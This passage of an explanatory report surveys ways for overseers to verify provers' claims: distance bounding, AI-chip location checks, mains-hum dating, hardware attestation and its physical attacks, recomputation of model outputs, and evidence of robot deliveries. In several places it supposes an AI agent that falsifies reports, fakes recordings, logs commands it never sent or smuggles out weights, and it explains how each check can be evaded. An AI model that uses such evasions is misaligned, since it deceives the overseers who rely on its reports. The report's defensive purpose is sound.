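The secrets have to be kept for different lengths of time. The start time of a silence only has to stay secret until the silence begins, because an attacker gains nothing from learning it afterward. A lamp's code has to stay secret for as long as somebody might pass off an edited copy of the video as the original, which for a political speech could be years. A later leak of the code is less of a risk if an overseer receives the footage immediately and keeps it safe.

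An AI agent that runs a building may control the lights, heating and sensors through the same computer. If it can read the random numbers there, it can adjust its false reports to match them, and the theorem no longer applies. The overseer would need a separate device that the agent cannot read or alter to generate the numbers and add them to the commands.

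## Response time as evidence of distance and location

When a prover relays a challenge to a genuine device elsewhere, the answer is genuine but slightly late. A verifier with a precise enough clock can rule out a distant prover, because no signal travels faster than light. The deadlines for SIMPL systems rule out slow simulations in a similar way.

### The speed-of-light bound

Suppose a verifier sends a radio challenge to a prover at distance *d*, who takes time *p* to produce a reply. The signal crosses the distance twice at the speed of light, *c*, or slower, so the round-trip time *t* is at least 2*d*/*c* + *p*. Rearranging gives the greatest possible distance:

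*d* ≤ *c*(*t* − *p*)/2.

Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an error of one nanosecond in the timing changes the bound by 15 cm.

The formula gives only an upper limit on the prover's distance. A prover can seem farther away than it is by waiting before it replies, but it could seem closer only by replying before the challenge arrived.

The verifier must also avoid overestimating *p*, which would make the prover seem closer than it is. Suppose a reply takes 120 nanoseconds, and the verifier assumes that the prover's circuit needs 100 nanoseconds. The formula puts the prover within 3 m. But if the prover has secretly installed a circuit that needs only 10 nanoseconds, it could be 16.5 m away. The safe choice is to subtract only the shortest processing time that any prover could achieve, or nothing at all.

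Over long distances, the transmission medium also matters. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal can cover roughly 100 km of fibre each way in a one-millisecond round trip. A radio signal could cover almost 150 km each way in the same time. A verifier who assumes fibre gets a tighter bound, but a prover with a radio link could be farther away than that bound implies.

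Timing sound would be much easier, since an error of a millisecond would change the measured distance by only 17 cm. But a cheat could send the signal most of the way by radio, which is almost a million times as fast.

### One bit at a time

Distance-bounding protocols use this limit to test who is nearby. In the 1993 conference paper *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, Brands and Chaum (1994) proposed timing the exchange of single bits. Creating a digital signature can take about a millisecond, long enough for light to travel 150 km and back, so their protocol does the slow cryptography before and after the timed part.

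The prover chooses a random string of bits, *R*, and sends a cryptographic commitment to it, which hides the string but prevents the prover from changing it later. The verifier then sends random challenge bits one at a time. The prover immediately answers 0 if the challenge bit equals the corresponding bit of *R*, and 1 if they differ. For example, if *R* is 1011 and the challenges are 0110, the answers are 1101. Afterward, the prover reveals *R* and signs the whole exchange.

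A prover that is too far away has to guess each answer because it must send it before the challenge arrives. Its chance of passing *n* rounds is (1/2)ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20 rounds, as with SIMPL systems.

*An RFID distance bounding protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) describes a version for cheap contactless tags. The tag and the verifier use a shared secret key to calculate two new lists of bits for each session. Each challenge bit selects the list the tag answers from, so the tag only has to look up a bit. This is simpler, but an attacker who obtains one of the two lists from the tag in advance can answer half of the challenges and guess the rest, for a 3/4 chance of passing each round. Reducing the overall chance to one in a million takes 48 rounds instead of 20.

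Their protocol also tolerates some wrong bits, because very fast radio exchanges are noisy. If the verifier allows 2 mistakes in 48 rounds, the attacker's chance of passing rises from one in a million to about one in 7,000.

Ordinary communication equipment can make response time an unreliable test of distance. *So Near and Yet So Far*, by Clulow, Hancke and colleagues, showed that several proposed protocols let a dishonest prover gain time by sending guessed bits early, and that channels not designed for minimal delay weaken the distance bound. At a million bits a second, a single bit lasts a microsecond, long enough for light to travel 150 m and back. A verifier therefore needs special radio hardware to check whether something is in the same room.

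### Relays and accomplices

A relay only makes matters worse for the cheat, as *Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) explains, because carrying the messages takes time and so increases the measured distance. The tenant who forwards the landlord's unusual word to a neighbour has minutes to do it. A distance-bounding exchange would leave nanoseconds. Researchers distinguish four kinds of fraud:

| Fraud | Who cheats | What the verifier wrongly believes |
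|---|---|---|
| Distance fraud | A distant prover | The prover is nearby |
| Mafia fraud, or relay | Outsiders between the verifier and an honest prover | The honest prover is nearby |
| Terrorist fraud | A distant prover with an accomplice near the verifier | The prover is nearby |
| Distance hijacking | A distant prover who exploits an honest one nearby | The dishonest prover is nearby |

According to *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (2014), Desmedt, Bengio and Goutier described mafia fraud in 1987 as an attack on a protocol for proving identity. Encryption does not stop the attack, because outside attackers can forward messages they don't understand.

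An overseer who distrusts the prover has to worry most about distance fraud and terrorist fraud. Protocols against terrorist fraud try to ensure that a prover can't help an accomplice without giving away its long-term key. A prover willing to hand over the key can still cheat, and the distance bound then applies to the accomplice. The key therefore has to be in hardware that the prover can't copy it from.

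### Why more verifiers do not solve the problem

One verifier's measurement places the prover somewhere inside a circle. With three verifiers around the claimed position, a lone prover cannot fake a different position inside the triangle they form. Any such position is closer to at least one verifier than the prover really is, so the prover would have to answer that verifier sooner than the signal's travel time allows.

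Several provers working together can defeat location checks based on response time. In *Position Based Cryptography*, Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) asked whether someone's location could serve as their only credential, without a secret key. They proved that this is impossible with non-quantum messages in the standard model, where accomplices can occupy any place except the claimed one. The result holds even if some calculations are assumed to be too hard for the accomplices.

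The reason is that copies of an ordinary message can be in two places at once. If two verifiers are 6 km apart, an honest prover halfway between them receives both their messages after about 10 microseconds, the time light takes to cover 3 km, and its answers arrive after 20. Two accomplices, each 1.5 km from a different verifier, can produce the same result with nobody in the middle. Each can have both messages after 15 microseconds and return a correct answer to the nearer verifier after 20. The verifiers receive the same answers at the same times in both cases, so no calculation on those answers can tell the cases apart.

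Chandran and colleagues found a scheme that works if the accomplices cannot store much information. However, *Position-Based Cryptography And Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017) points out that their security proofs also needed a strong limit on what each accomplice can calculate from its inputs. Storage is cheap, so relying on a storage limit would be risky against a well-funded prover.

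### Quantum position verification

As in quantum readout, an attacker cannot copy quantum messages, so the accomplices lose their main advantage. In a typical protocol, one verifier sends a photon and a string of bits, and the other sends a second string. The two strings together determine which of two measurements the prover should make on the photon. The prover makes the measurement and sends the result to both verifiers.

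In the example above, the accomplice that catches the photon doesn't learn which measurement to make until 15 microseconds in. It can still answer the nearer verifier on time, but the result takes another 15 microseconds to reach the farther one and arrives 10 microseconds late. If it forwards the photon to the other accomplice to measure, the farther verifier gets the result on time but the nearer one gets it late.

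The accomplices can do better if they share entangled particles, whose measurement results remain linked at any distance. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues) proved that no quantum scheme is secure if the accomplices can share an arbitrarily large entangled state. This rules out unconditional security, but some schemes may still be hard to break because large entangled states are difficult to prepare and store. Later protocols aim for security against attackers with limited entanglement.

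Lost photons create another weakness. An accomplice who guesses the measurement will be right half the time and can report the rest as lost. This works if the verifiers expect an honest prover to lose at least half the photons, and good optical fibre loses half its light in about 15 km. *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* (2026) presents a protocol and experiment that address this problem for city-sized networks.

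If the honest parties use fibre, they also give extra time to attackers who communicate through the air, because light is slower in fibre than in air (*Towards experimental demonstration of quantum position verification using true single photons*, 2025).

*Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* describes a 2026 experiment in which a prover was placed between two verifiers, about 0.98 km from each. The experiment used weak laser pulses instead of true single photons. The pulses averaged 0.52 photons each, so about 59% of them would have contained none. Each verification took 10 million rounds, and all five trials succeeded. The prover took up to 247.8 nanoseconds to respond, which the researchers converted into a verification range of 74.3 m. By the distance formula, that is about 37 m on either side of the claimed position.

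The result is good enough to distinguish two buildings a street apart, over a total distance of about 2 km. All five trials tested an honest prover, so security against attackers depends on the mathematical analysis and its assumptions about what attackers can do.

### Locating AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers often route them through third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rules, has too few staff to visit every data centre. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), rates delay-based schemes as the most promising way to check where chips are.

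A trusted *landmark server* at a known location sends a chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs a reply with a key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine the delays from several landmarks to find the region that contains the chip.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark there gets a reply from it in 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 km, even if the signal travelled at full light speed. Mainland China is more than 1,500 km away, so any reply within 10 milliseconds would rule out the chip being there. For a chip in Hanoi, about 140 km from the Chinese border, the reply would have to arrive within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China. A chip that really is in Hanoi might well miss that deadline, because internet traffic takes indirect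 routes and waits at routers. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since extra delay can only make a chip look farther away.

Satellite navigation is less suitable because its signals are too weak to reach the inside of most data centres and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated the delay method on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also cites an IAPS estimate that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The demonstration used rented cloud servers, so new ones might be unnecessary.

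FAI's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports legislation on the subject, gives response-time checks a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Tech Times report cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, those distances correspond to round-trip errors of about 1 and 0.3 milliseconds. Either accuracy would usually be enough to identify the country, but not to reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres.

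These figures measure how accurately the method estimates a position, not what it can prove about a dishonest owner, who can shift the estimate by adding delays selectively. The upper limits on distance still hold as long as nobody has extracted the chip's key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that extracting the key may be possible with physical access.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the method's effectiveness as high and its intrusiveness as low, but note that it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They suggest using it as a continuous first check, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

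Inspections have weaknesses too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment that accuses three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with the right serial-number stickers. A replica can't sign a reply to a landmark, but a correct reply from a real chip in Malaysia doesn't show who is using the chip. The user could be a company in China that rents it over the internet.

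### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional chip-monitoring service, in 2025. It checks the chips' identity cryptographically and, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), uses server data and communication delays to assess whether the chips are in authorised places. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already monitors more than 100,000 chips.

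Nvidia did not give a start date or say what would happen to companies that refuse. Voltgrid News also reports that the signed identity checks work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which would leave out the older H100. Nvidia has not published test results showing how well the service withstands an owner who tries to deceive it.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some kind of check. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond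 to requests to confirm this.

The bill was not yet law on 4 December 2026, but it was close. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

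Even if the Act passes, it may not lead to delay-based checks. The version that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, but lets the department choose among several, including periodic audits of the buyer's site (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for each visit.

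### Dating a recording by the mains hum

A timed exchange has to happen live, so it cannot help with a recording that already exists. *Electric network frequency analysis* can sometimes use the faint hum of mains electricity in a recording to show when somebody made it.

Mains current alternates at about 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in most of the world and 60 in North America. The exact frequency drifts, usually by a few hundredths of a hertz, as the balance between demand and generation changes. The drift is irregular but almost the same everywhere on a connected grid. Microphones near mains-powered equipment often pick up its hum, even if the recorder runs on batteries. An analyst isolates the hum, measures its frequency every second or so, and looks for the same sequence in an archive of grid frequency readings. The Metropolitan Police in London have kept such an archive since about 2005.

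The recorder's own clock complicates the match. If it runs 0.02% slow, a 50 Hz hum appears 0.01 Hz too high throughout the recording. The table shows a short example, in thousandths of a hertz above or below 50 Hz:

| | 1st reading | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | +30 | +20 | 0 | −10 |
| Archive at the true time | +20 | +10 | −10 | −20 |
| Archive at another time | +20 | +20 | +10 | −10 |

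The squared differences add up to 400 for the true time and 200 for the other, so choosing the smaller sum gives the wrong time. The correlation coefficient, which ignores a constant shift, is 1 for the true time and about 0.90 for the other. Huijbregtse and Geradts recommended correlation for this reason in a 2009 study of recordings shorter than ten minutes.

Accuracy depends heavily on the length of the recording and the strength of the hum. A long, clear recording can match the archive to within a few seconds. A short one may fit several unrelated times about equally well, and an archive that covers years offers many more chances for a false match. Heavy compression can remove the hum.

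Video can carry the same signal without sound, because many mains-powered lamps flicker at twice the mains frequency. A camera taking 30 frames a second is too slow to record a 100 Hz flicker directly, but the flicker shows up as a slower variation at 10 Hz. Garg, Varna and colleagues showed in 2013 that an analyst could use this flicker to date indoor video.

The mains hum in a recording identifies the electrical grid where it was made, but not the building. One synchronised grid stretches from Portugal to Turkey, so a recording from Lisbon would have almost the same hum pattern as one made in Warsaw at the same moment.

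The hum is also public, unlike the code in a secret flickering lamp. Anyone with access to a socket can record it, although nobody can predict its pattern in detail. In 2012 Chuang, Garg and Wu showed that a forger could remove the hum from a recording and add a different one, and they studied ways to detect the change. The method therefore works best on recordings by people who had no reason to think about the hum. An AI agent that knows about the check could add the right pattern to a fabricated recording, but only after the claimed recording time had passed. An overseer who demanded the recording immediately would leave the agent little time to do this.

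## Hardware attestation and outside measurements of computers

A timed reply from an AI chip limits how far away the chip can be, but it doesn't show what the chip is running. An overseer may also want to know whether a server loaded the approved model or a different one. The overseer can't find out by asking the server's software, because altered software can give the same answer as the original. Sokolov's *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that the signature on an agent's log shows which key signed it, but not what software was using the key. *Attestation* is meant to provide this information through a signed report about the state of a device, which someone outside the device checks.

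### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the core of the operating system (the kernel), and the kernel loads everything else. In *measured boot*, each stage calculates a hash of the next one before running it. This hash is called a measurement. A security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), folds each measurement into a register:

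new = H(old || measurement).

H is the hash function, and || means that the two strings are joined end to end.

In a toy version, the register starts at 0, and instead of hashing, the chip multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The approved bootloader, kernel and AI model have measurements of 17, 42 and 8. Somebody then alters the kernel, which changes its measurement to 43.

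| After loading | Approved software | Altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 17 | 17 |
| Kernel | 61 | 62 |
| AI model | 35 | 42 |

The altered kernel can misreport what it loads next, but the bootloader recorded the kernel's own measurement before the kernel ran. Software can add to the register but can't overwrite it, and the register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts. In the toy version, the altered kernel could still hide the change by reporting a measurement of 1 for the model, which would bring the register back to 35. With a real 256-bit hash, finding a number that does this is practically impossible.

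Measured boot doesn't stop the altered kernel from running, so a verifier has to check the register. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the TPM signs it together with the register values to produce a *quote*. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the registers with *reference values*, the values approved software would produce.

Sokolov tried this on a TPM emulated in software, with one register holding a stand-in for the measurement of an AI model. A fresh quote from the approved state passed. When he changed the model's measurement, the signature was still valid but the registers no longer matched. An old quote failed when he replayed it against a new random number. He also included a hash of an agent's recorded result in the signed data, and a forged result failed the check. These four cases show the protocol works as designed, but tests on an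 emulated TPM don't measure how well a real chip resists attack. Sokolov also notes that not all current systems measure the model file, and without that step a quote can't show which model is loaded.

Measurements describe software at the moment it loads. If an attacker later exploits a bug in an approved program, the register stays the same. An approved model with the right hash can still write a false report about its work.

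### The roles in RATS

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published a common vocabulary for attestation as RFC 9334. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define these main roles:

| Role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | A server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The chip's manufacturer |
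| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The software's publisher |
| Verifier | Tests the evidence against a policy | A checking service |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | An overseer |

RATS therefore splits the usual job of a verifier in two. An overseer can do both parts or leave the technical part to a specialist. In the "passport" arrangement, the server gets a result from the checking service and shows it to whoever asks. In the "background check" arrangement, the server gives its evidence to the overseer, who forwards it to the checking service. A server with a passport could keep showing it after its software has changed, so the overseer needs a limit on the result's age.

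Each stage of the boot measures the next, but nothing measures the first stage, which is called a *root of trust*. Attestation assumes that this component is trustworthy and can't prove it, so the overseer usually relies on the manufacturer's assurance. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who physically possesses a device can attack it in many ways, so a verifier might trust a device on its own premises but not an identical one that belongs to someone else.

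### Trusted execution environments

A server runs a lot of software, and a flaw in any of it could undermine measured boot. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area that the rest of the machine's software is not supposed to be able to read or change. Intel's SGX protects part of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, even from the *hypervisor*, the program that runs the server's virtual machines. The processor encrypts the protected memory, measures what the virtual machine contained when it started, and signs a report on request. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, the report lets a remote party check that a virtual machine is using TDX and that the components it depends on are up to date.

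Most AI computation happens on graphics processors (GPUs), which the main processor's protection doesn't cover by itself. Nvidia extended this kind of protection to GPUs with the H100, which it announced in 2022. The GPU measures its own firmware, signs a report with a key installed at the factory, and encrypts the data it exchanges with the protected virtual machine. The report shows that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware in protected mode. To find out which AI model the GPU is running, the verifier also needs the main processor's report on the software that sends the GPU its work. The verifier therefore has to trust two manufacturers and assume that nobody has extracted a key from either chip.

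The protection slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7% when Zhu, Yin and colleagues tested it on Nvidia's H100 generation in 2024. The slowdown came mainly from the encrypted transfers and was close to zero for large models and long texts.

### What physical access does to the guarantee

In September and October 2025, researchers published the Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks on TEEs. A fourth attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. All four require physical access to the server.

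| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 |
| WireTap | Access to the server | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | Access to the server and control of its kernel | About $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |
| DDRop | One brief visit and control of the server's software | $159 in parts | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |

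KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, cites data centre maintenance staff as an example of people with enough access. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, but *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

The most serious result for an overseer is that WireTap and TEE.fail extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. TEE.fail forged a report full of meaningless measurements that passed at Intel's highest trust level. Nvidia's GPUs were affected too, because their protection depends on the processor's. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with the stolen keys could run AI workloads without TEE protection.

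Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. In its replies to the Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) and TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) attacks, AMD gave the same reason for planning no fixes. AMD has made an exception for a different problem that needs physical access. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes released in December 2025 as an extra precaution.

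That position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. The bank mainly worries about hackers and careless administrators, and armed guards keep strangers away from the machines. The position is much less reassuring when the prover owns the building, because the prover then has all the access these attacks require. Fabrication goes from practically impossible to costing less than a phone.

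### Changes in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could give a virtual machine with a backdoor the launch measurement of a legitimate one. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Intel TDX, and it also works in TDX's stronger protection mode. Unlike in TEE.fail, the attacker doesn't need to steal a signing key.

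The attack works because the processors in these products encrypt a server's memory but can't tell whether its contents are current, so old data can pass as new. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the designers left out a guarantee that memory is current so that encryption could cover the large amounts of memory that cloud servers use. The random number in a quote doesn't prevent the attack, because it shows only that the quote itself is new.

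Other attacks in 2026 did not require physical access to the server. Tom's Hardware described a flaw called Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud host read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports.

Attestation is also vulnerable to relay attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that protects web traffic. A client could check a genuine server and then unknowingly send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

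Both relay and physical attacks make it important to know whose building a server is in. The forum post's author, who works on TEE networks, explains that a TDX report from Google's cloud looks the same as one from a machine in a basement, because Google doesn't sign anything that ties the processor to its premises. Microsoft's and Amazon's systems include such a signature. Intel's proposed remedy is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, which *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines as a signed statement that a particular platform belongs to a named owner. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, has announced a first version of the supporting software, which extracts the identifiers these statements need.

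An endorsement helps a customer who trusts Google and wants to be sure of dealing with Google, but not an overseer who suspects the owner. A scheme called Proof of Cloud is closer to what that overseer needs, because human witnesses confirm which provider controls a given processor. But they have to check each processor individually, which would be slow for a large data centre, and the planned continuous monitoring does not exist yet.

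Manufacturers are also changing their products. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX from later server processors and concentrate on TDX, but will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips (TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). These are specialised for security-critical equipment, so they don't protect the servers that run large AI models.

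### Judging code by its running time

*Software-based attestation* needs no secret key in the device. The verifier sends a random number, which the device uses to choose an unpredictable sequence of locations in its own memory. The device combines the contents of those locations into a checksum. The verifier knows what the memory should contain, so it can calculate the correct checksum and compare the two.

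Altered software could keep a copy of the original code and read from that instead, but it would have to spend time checking each address to decide whether to redirect the read. In 2004, Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues built an early version called SWATT for small embedded devices. Each pass through its main loop took 23 processor cycles, and the extra check added at least 3, making an altered device at least 13% slower. If an honest device takes 10 seconds, an altered one needs at least 11.3, so the verifier could set a deadline of 11 seconds.

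As with SIMPL systems, the deadline works only if nobody finds a faster way to calculate the answer. The verifier must also know exactly which hardware it is timing, and the device must not be able to get help from a faster computer. In 2009 Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues published attacks on several schemes of this kind. Some of the schemes' designers disputed the attacks.

A GPU makes the problem harder because it runs thousands of calculations at once, and any idle part of the chip could do the cheat's extra work. The checksum therefore has to keep the whole chip busy. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues designed SAGE to do this on Nvidia's A100, which lacks the kind of built-in protection the H100 has. The check runs before the user's program, so most of the overhead comes at the start. An SGX enclave on the same machine does the timing, which avoids network delays. But this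 makes SGX the root of trust, so an owner who can break SGX can also defeat the timing check.

### Power and network traffic

An overseer who distrusts everything inside a data centre can still measure what goes in and out. Energy use limits how much computation a site can have done. Suppose a treaty requires countries to declare any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws up to 700 watts. If it achieves 40% of its top speed, the run would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds and use about 49 gigawatt-hours. A site with H100s that used only 5 gigawatt-hours could not have done it, unless it had an unmeasured source of power. More efficient chips would need less energy, so the overseer also has to know which chips are there.

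The pattern of power use may reveal more than the total. In training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. Meta reported in 2024 that its power use could jump by tens of megawatts while it was training Llama 3. Answering users' questions produces a less regular pattern. In 2022 Tang, Samsi and colleagues at MIT published recordings of GPU activity, including power draw, and invited others to identify the type of AI model from them. The recordings came from ordinary jobs on a research cluster, so accuracy on them does not show how well a classifier would perform against a prover trying to disguise its activity. Disguise could be fairly easy, since operators already have an honest reason to smooth out power swings, which strain the grid.

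Training a model and running one also produce different amounts of network traffic. If two groups of chips train a model with 100 billion parameters together, the simplest method exchanges about 200 gigabytes at every step, at two bytes per parameter. A chatbot that writes 1,000 words a second sends out only several kilobytes of text a second. In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed that chips could have built-in limits on their connections to other chips, so that nobody could combine them into a large training cluster. But the amount of traffic depends on the training method. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method that matched ordinary training in their tests while communicating 500 times less. That reduction would bring the 200 gigabytes per step down to an average of 0.4 gigabytes.

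### Recomputing a sample

The most direct check is to repeat some of the work on a trusted computer. If 1% of the prover's answers are false, a verifier that repeats 300 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false answer. For a million answers, that means repeating only 0.03% of the work.

The comparison has to allow for small differences, because a computer's rounding depends on the order in which it adds numbers. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then another 4 gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. GPUs may add in a different order each time, and a tiny difference can change one word of a language model's output and then everything after it. Language models also choose words partly at random.

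TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues proposed in 2025, has the provider save a compressed record of the model's internal activity. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (pieces of words). The verifier runs the finished text through the claimed model and checks whether the resulting activity is close enough to the record. In the researchers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

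Those tests covered substitutions, but not fraud designed to pass the check. TOPLOC shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. A provider could generate an answer with a cheaper model and then run the claimed model on that answer only to produce the record.

Token-DiFR, by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), checks the model's choice of tokens. The provider and verifier agree on the random numbers used to choose them, so an honest provider has little freedom in what it outputs. With 300 tokens of output, the method distinguished a model compressed to 4-bit precision from the original with a ranking score above 0.999.

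Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) considered a compromised server that smuggles out a model's weights (the numbers that define it) by hiding them in its choice of words. On a model with 30 billion parameters, their check cut the information the server could hide to less than 0.5% of what it could otherwise send, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Smuggling the weights out would then take over 200 times as long.

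Checks on training have a weaker record. In *proof-of-learning*, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer saves copies of the model during training, and the verifier reruns some of the training steps between copies. Within about a year, Zhang and colleagues showed that a cheater could fake records that pass this check with much less work than training takes. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded in 2023 with a protocol that caught all the attacks known at the time, partly by making developers commit in advance to the random numbers used in training.

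Even a perfect comparison covers only the work that the prover discloses. A developer could honestly log every answer from 9,000 chips and not mention another 1,000. Counting the chips and metering the power could expose the gap. To address this problem, Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025 combining chip security features, separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers. They cautioned that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

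## Evidence that an agent acted in the physical world

When a robot reports that it left a parcel at a door, an overseer can't rerun the delivery the way they could rerun a sample of a language model's answers. They have to judge the claim from whatever records exist. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, explains why this is harder than checking work on a computer. A program can often look up the result of a digital action, such as the contents of a file, but evidence of a physical result may be incomplete, uncertain or late, and there is often no independent signal of success.

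### From the command to the doorstep

Suppose an AI agent runs a delivery robot, and its overseer receives the claim "the parcel was left at this door". The log may show a command to drive to the right address and put the parcel down, but the robot's map may put that address at the wrong house, or the agent may have logged a command it never sent.

An encoder measures how far a motor has turned, so it can confirm that a robot's motors ran and its gripper opened. But if the wheels slipped, the robot didn't travel as far as the encoder reading suggests. The parcel may also still be caught in the open gripper, which wouldn't change the gripper's encoder reading.

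A robot's photograph may be taken through a dirty lens or show a neighbour's door. Satellite positioning cannot always identify the door, because a phone's reading is typically off by about 5 m even under open sky, and the front doors of terraced houses can be that close together.

Software records a delivery with a time and an account name, but it may log "delivered" whenever a robot's gripper opens or the agent tells it to. The account also may not belong to whoever made the delivery. CBS News' *Who's really at your door?* (2026) describes food delivery drivers in California who used rented or stolen accounts to get around background checks.

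A delivery record can be falsified without faking a photograph. According to the Associated Press's *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025), a former driver pleaded guilty to conspiring with others to make DoorDash pay for deliveries that never happened. Prosecutors said the group used an employee's login to assign orders to its own driver accounts, marked the orders as delivered, then reset them and collected the payment again.

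Finally, a person or another AI system reviews the record. The reviewer may have only a few seconds, may never have seen the real door, or may rely on the same wrong map as the robot.

Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* lists what a robot's operator may need to keep: the sensor readings, the versions of the model and controller, the action the model proposed, the safety system's decision, the command to the motors, any human intervention, and the robot's response. An investigator could use these records to find which step failed, provided the software recorded them accurately.

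### Faked photographs of deliveries and damage

Authorities have confirmed the use of AI in a few cases. A court in Hengshan County, China, convicted a man of fraud for using AI to make pictures in which durians and other expensive fruit looked rotten. He used the pictures to claim refunds and resold the fruit, which was in good condition. The journalist 肖 (2026) reports in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* that he did this with more than 100 orders, worth over 16,000 yuan (about $2,400) in total.

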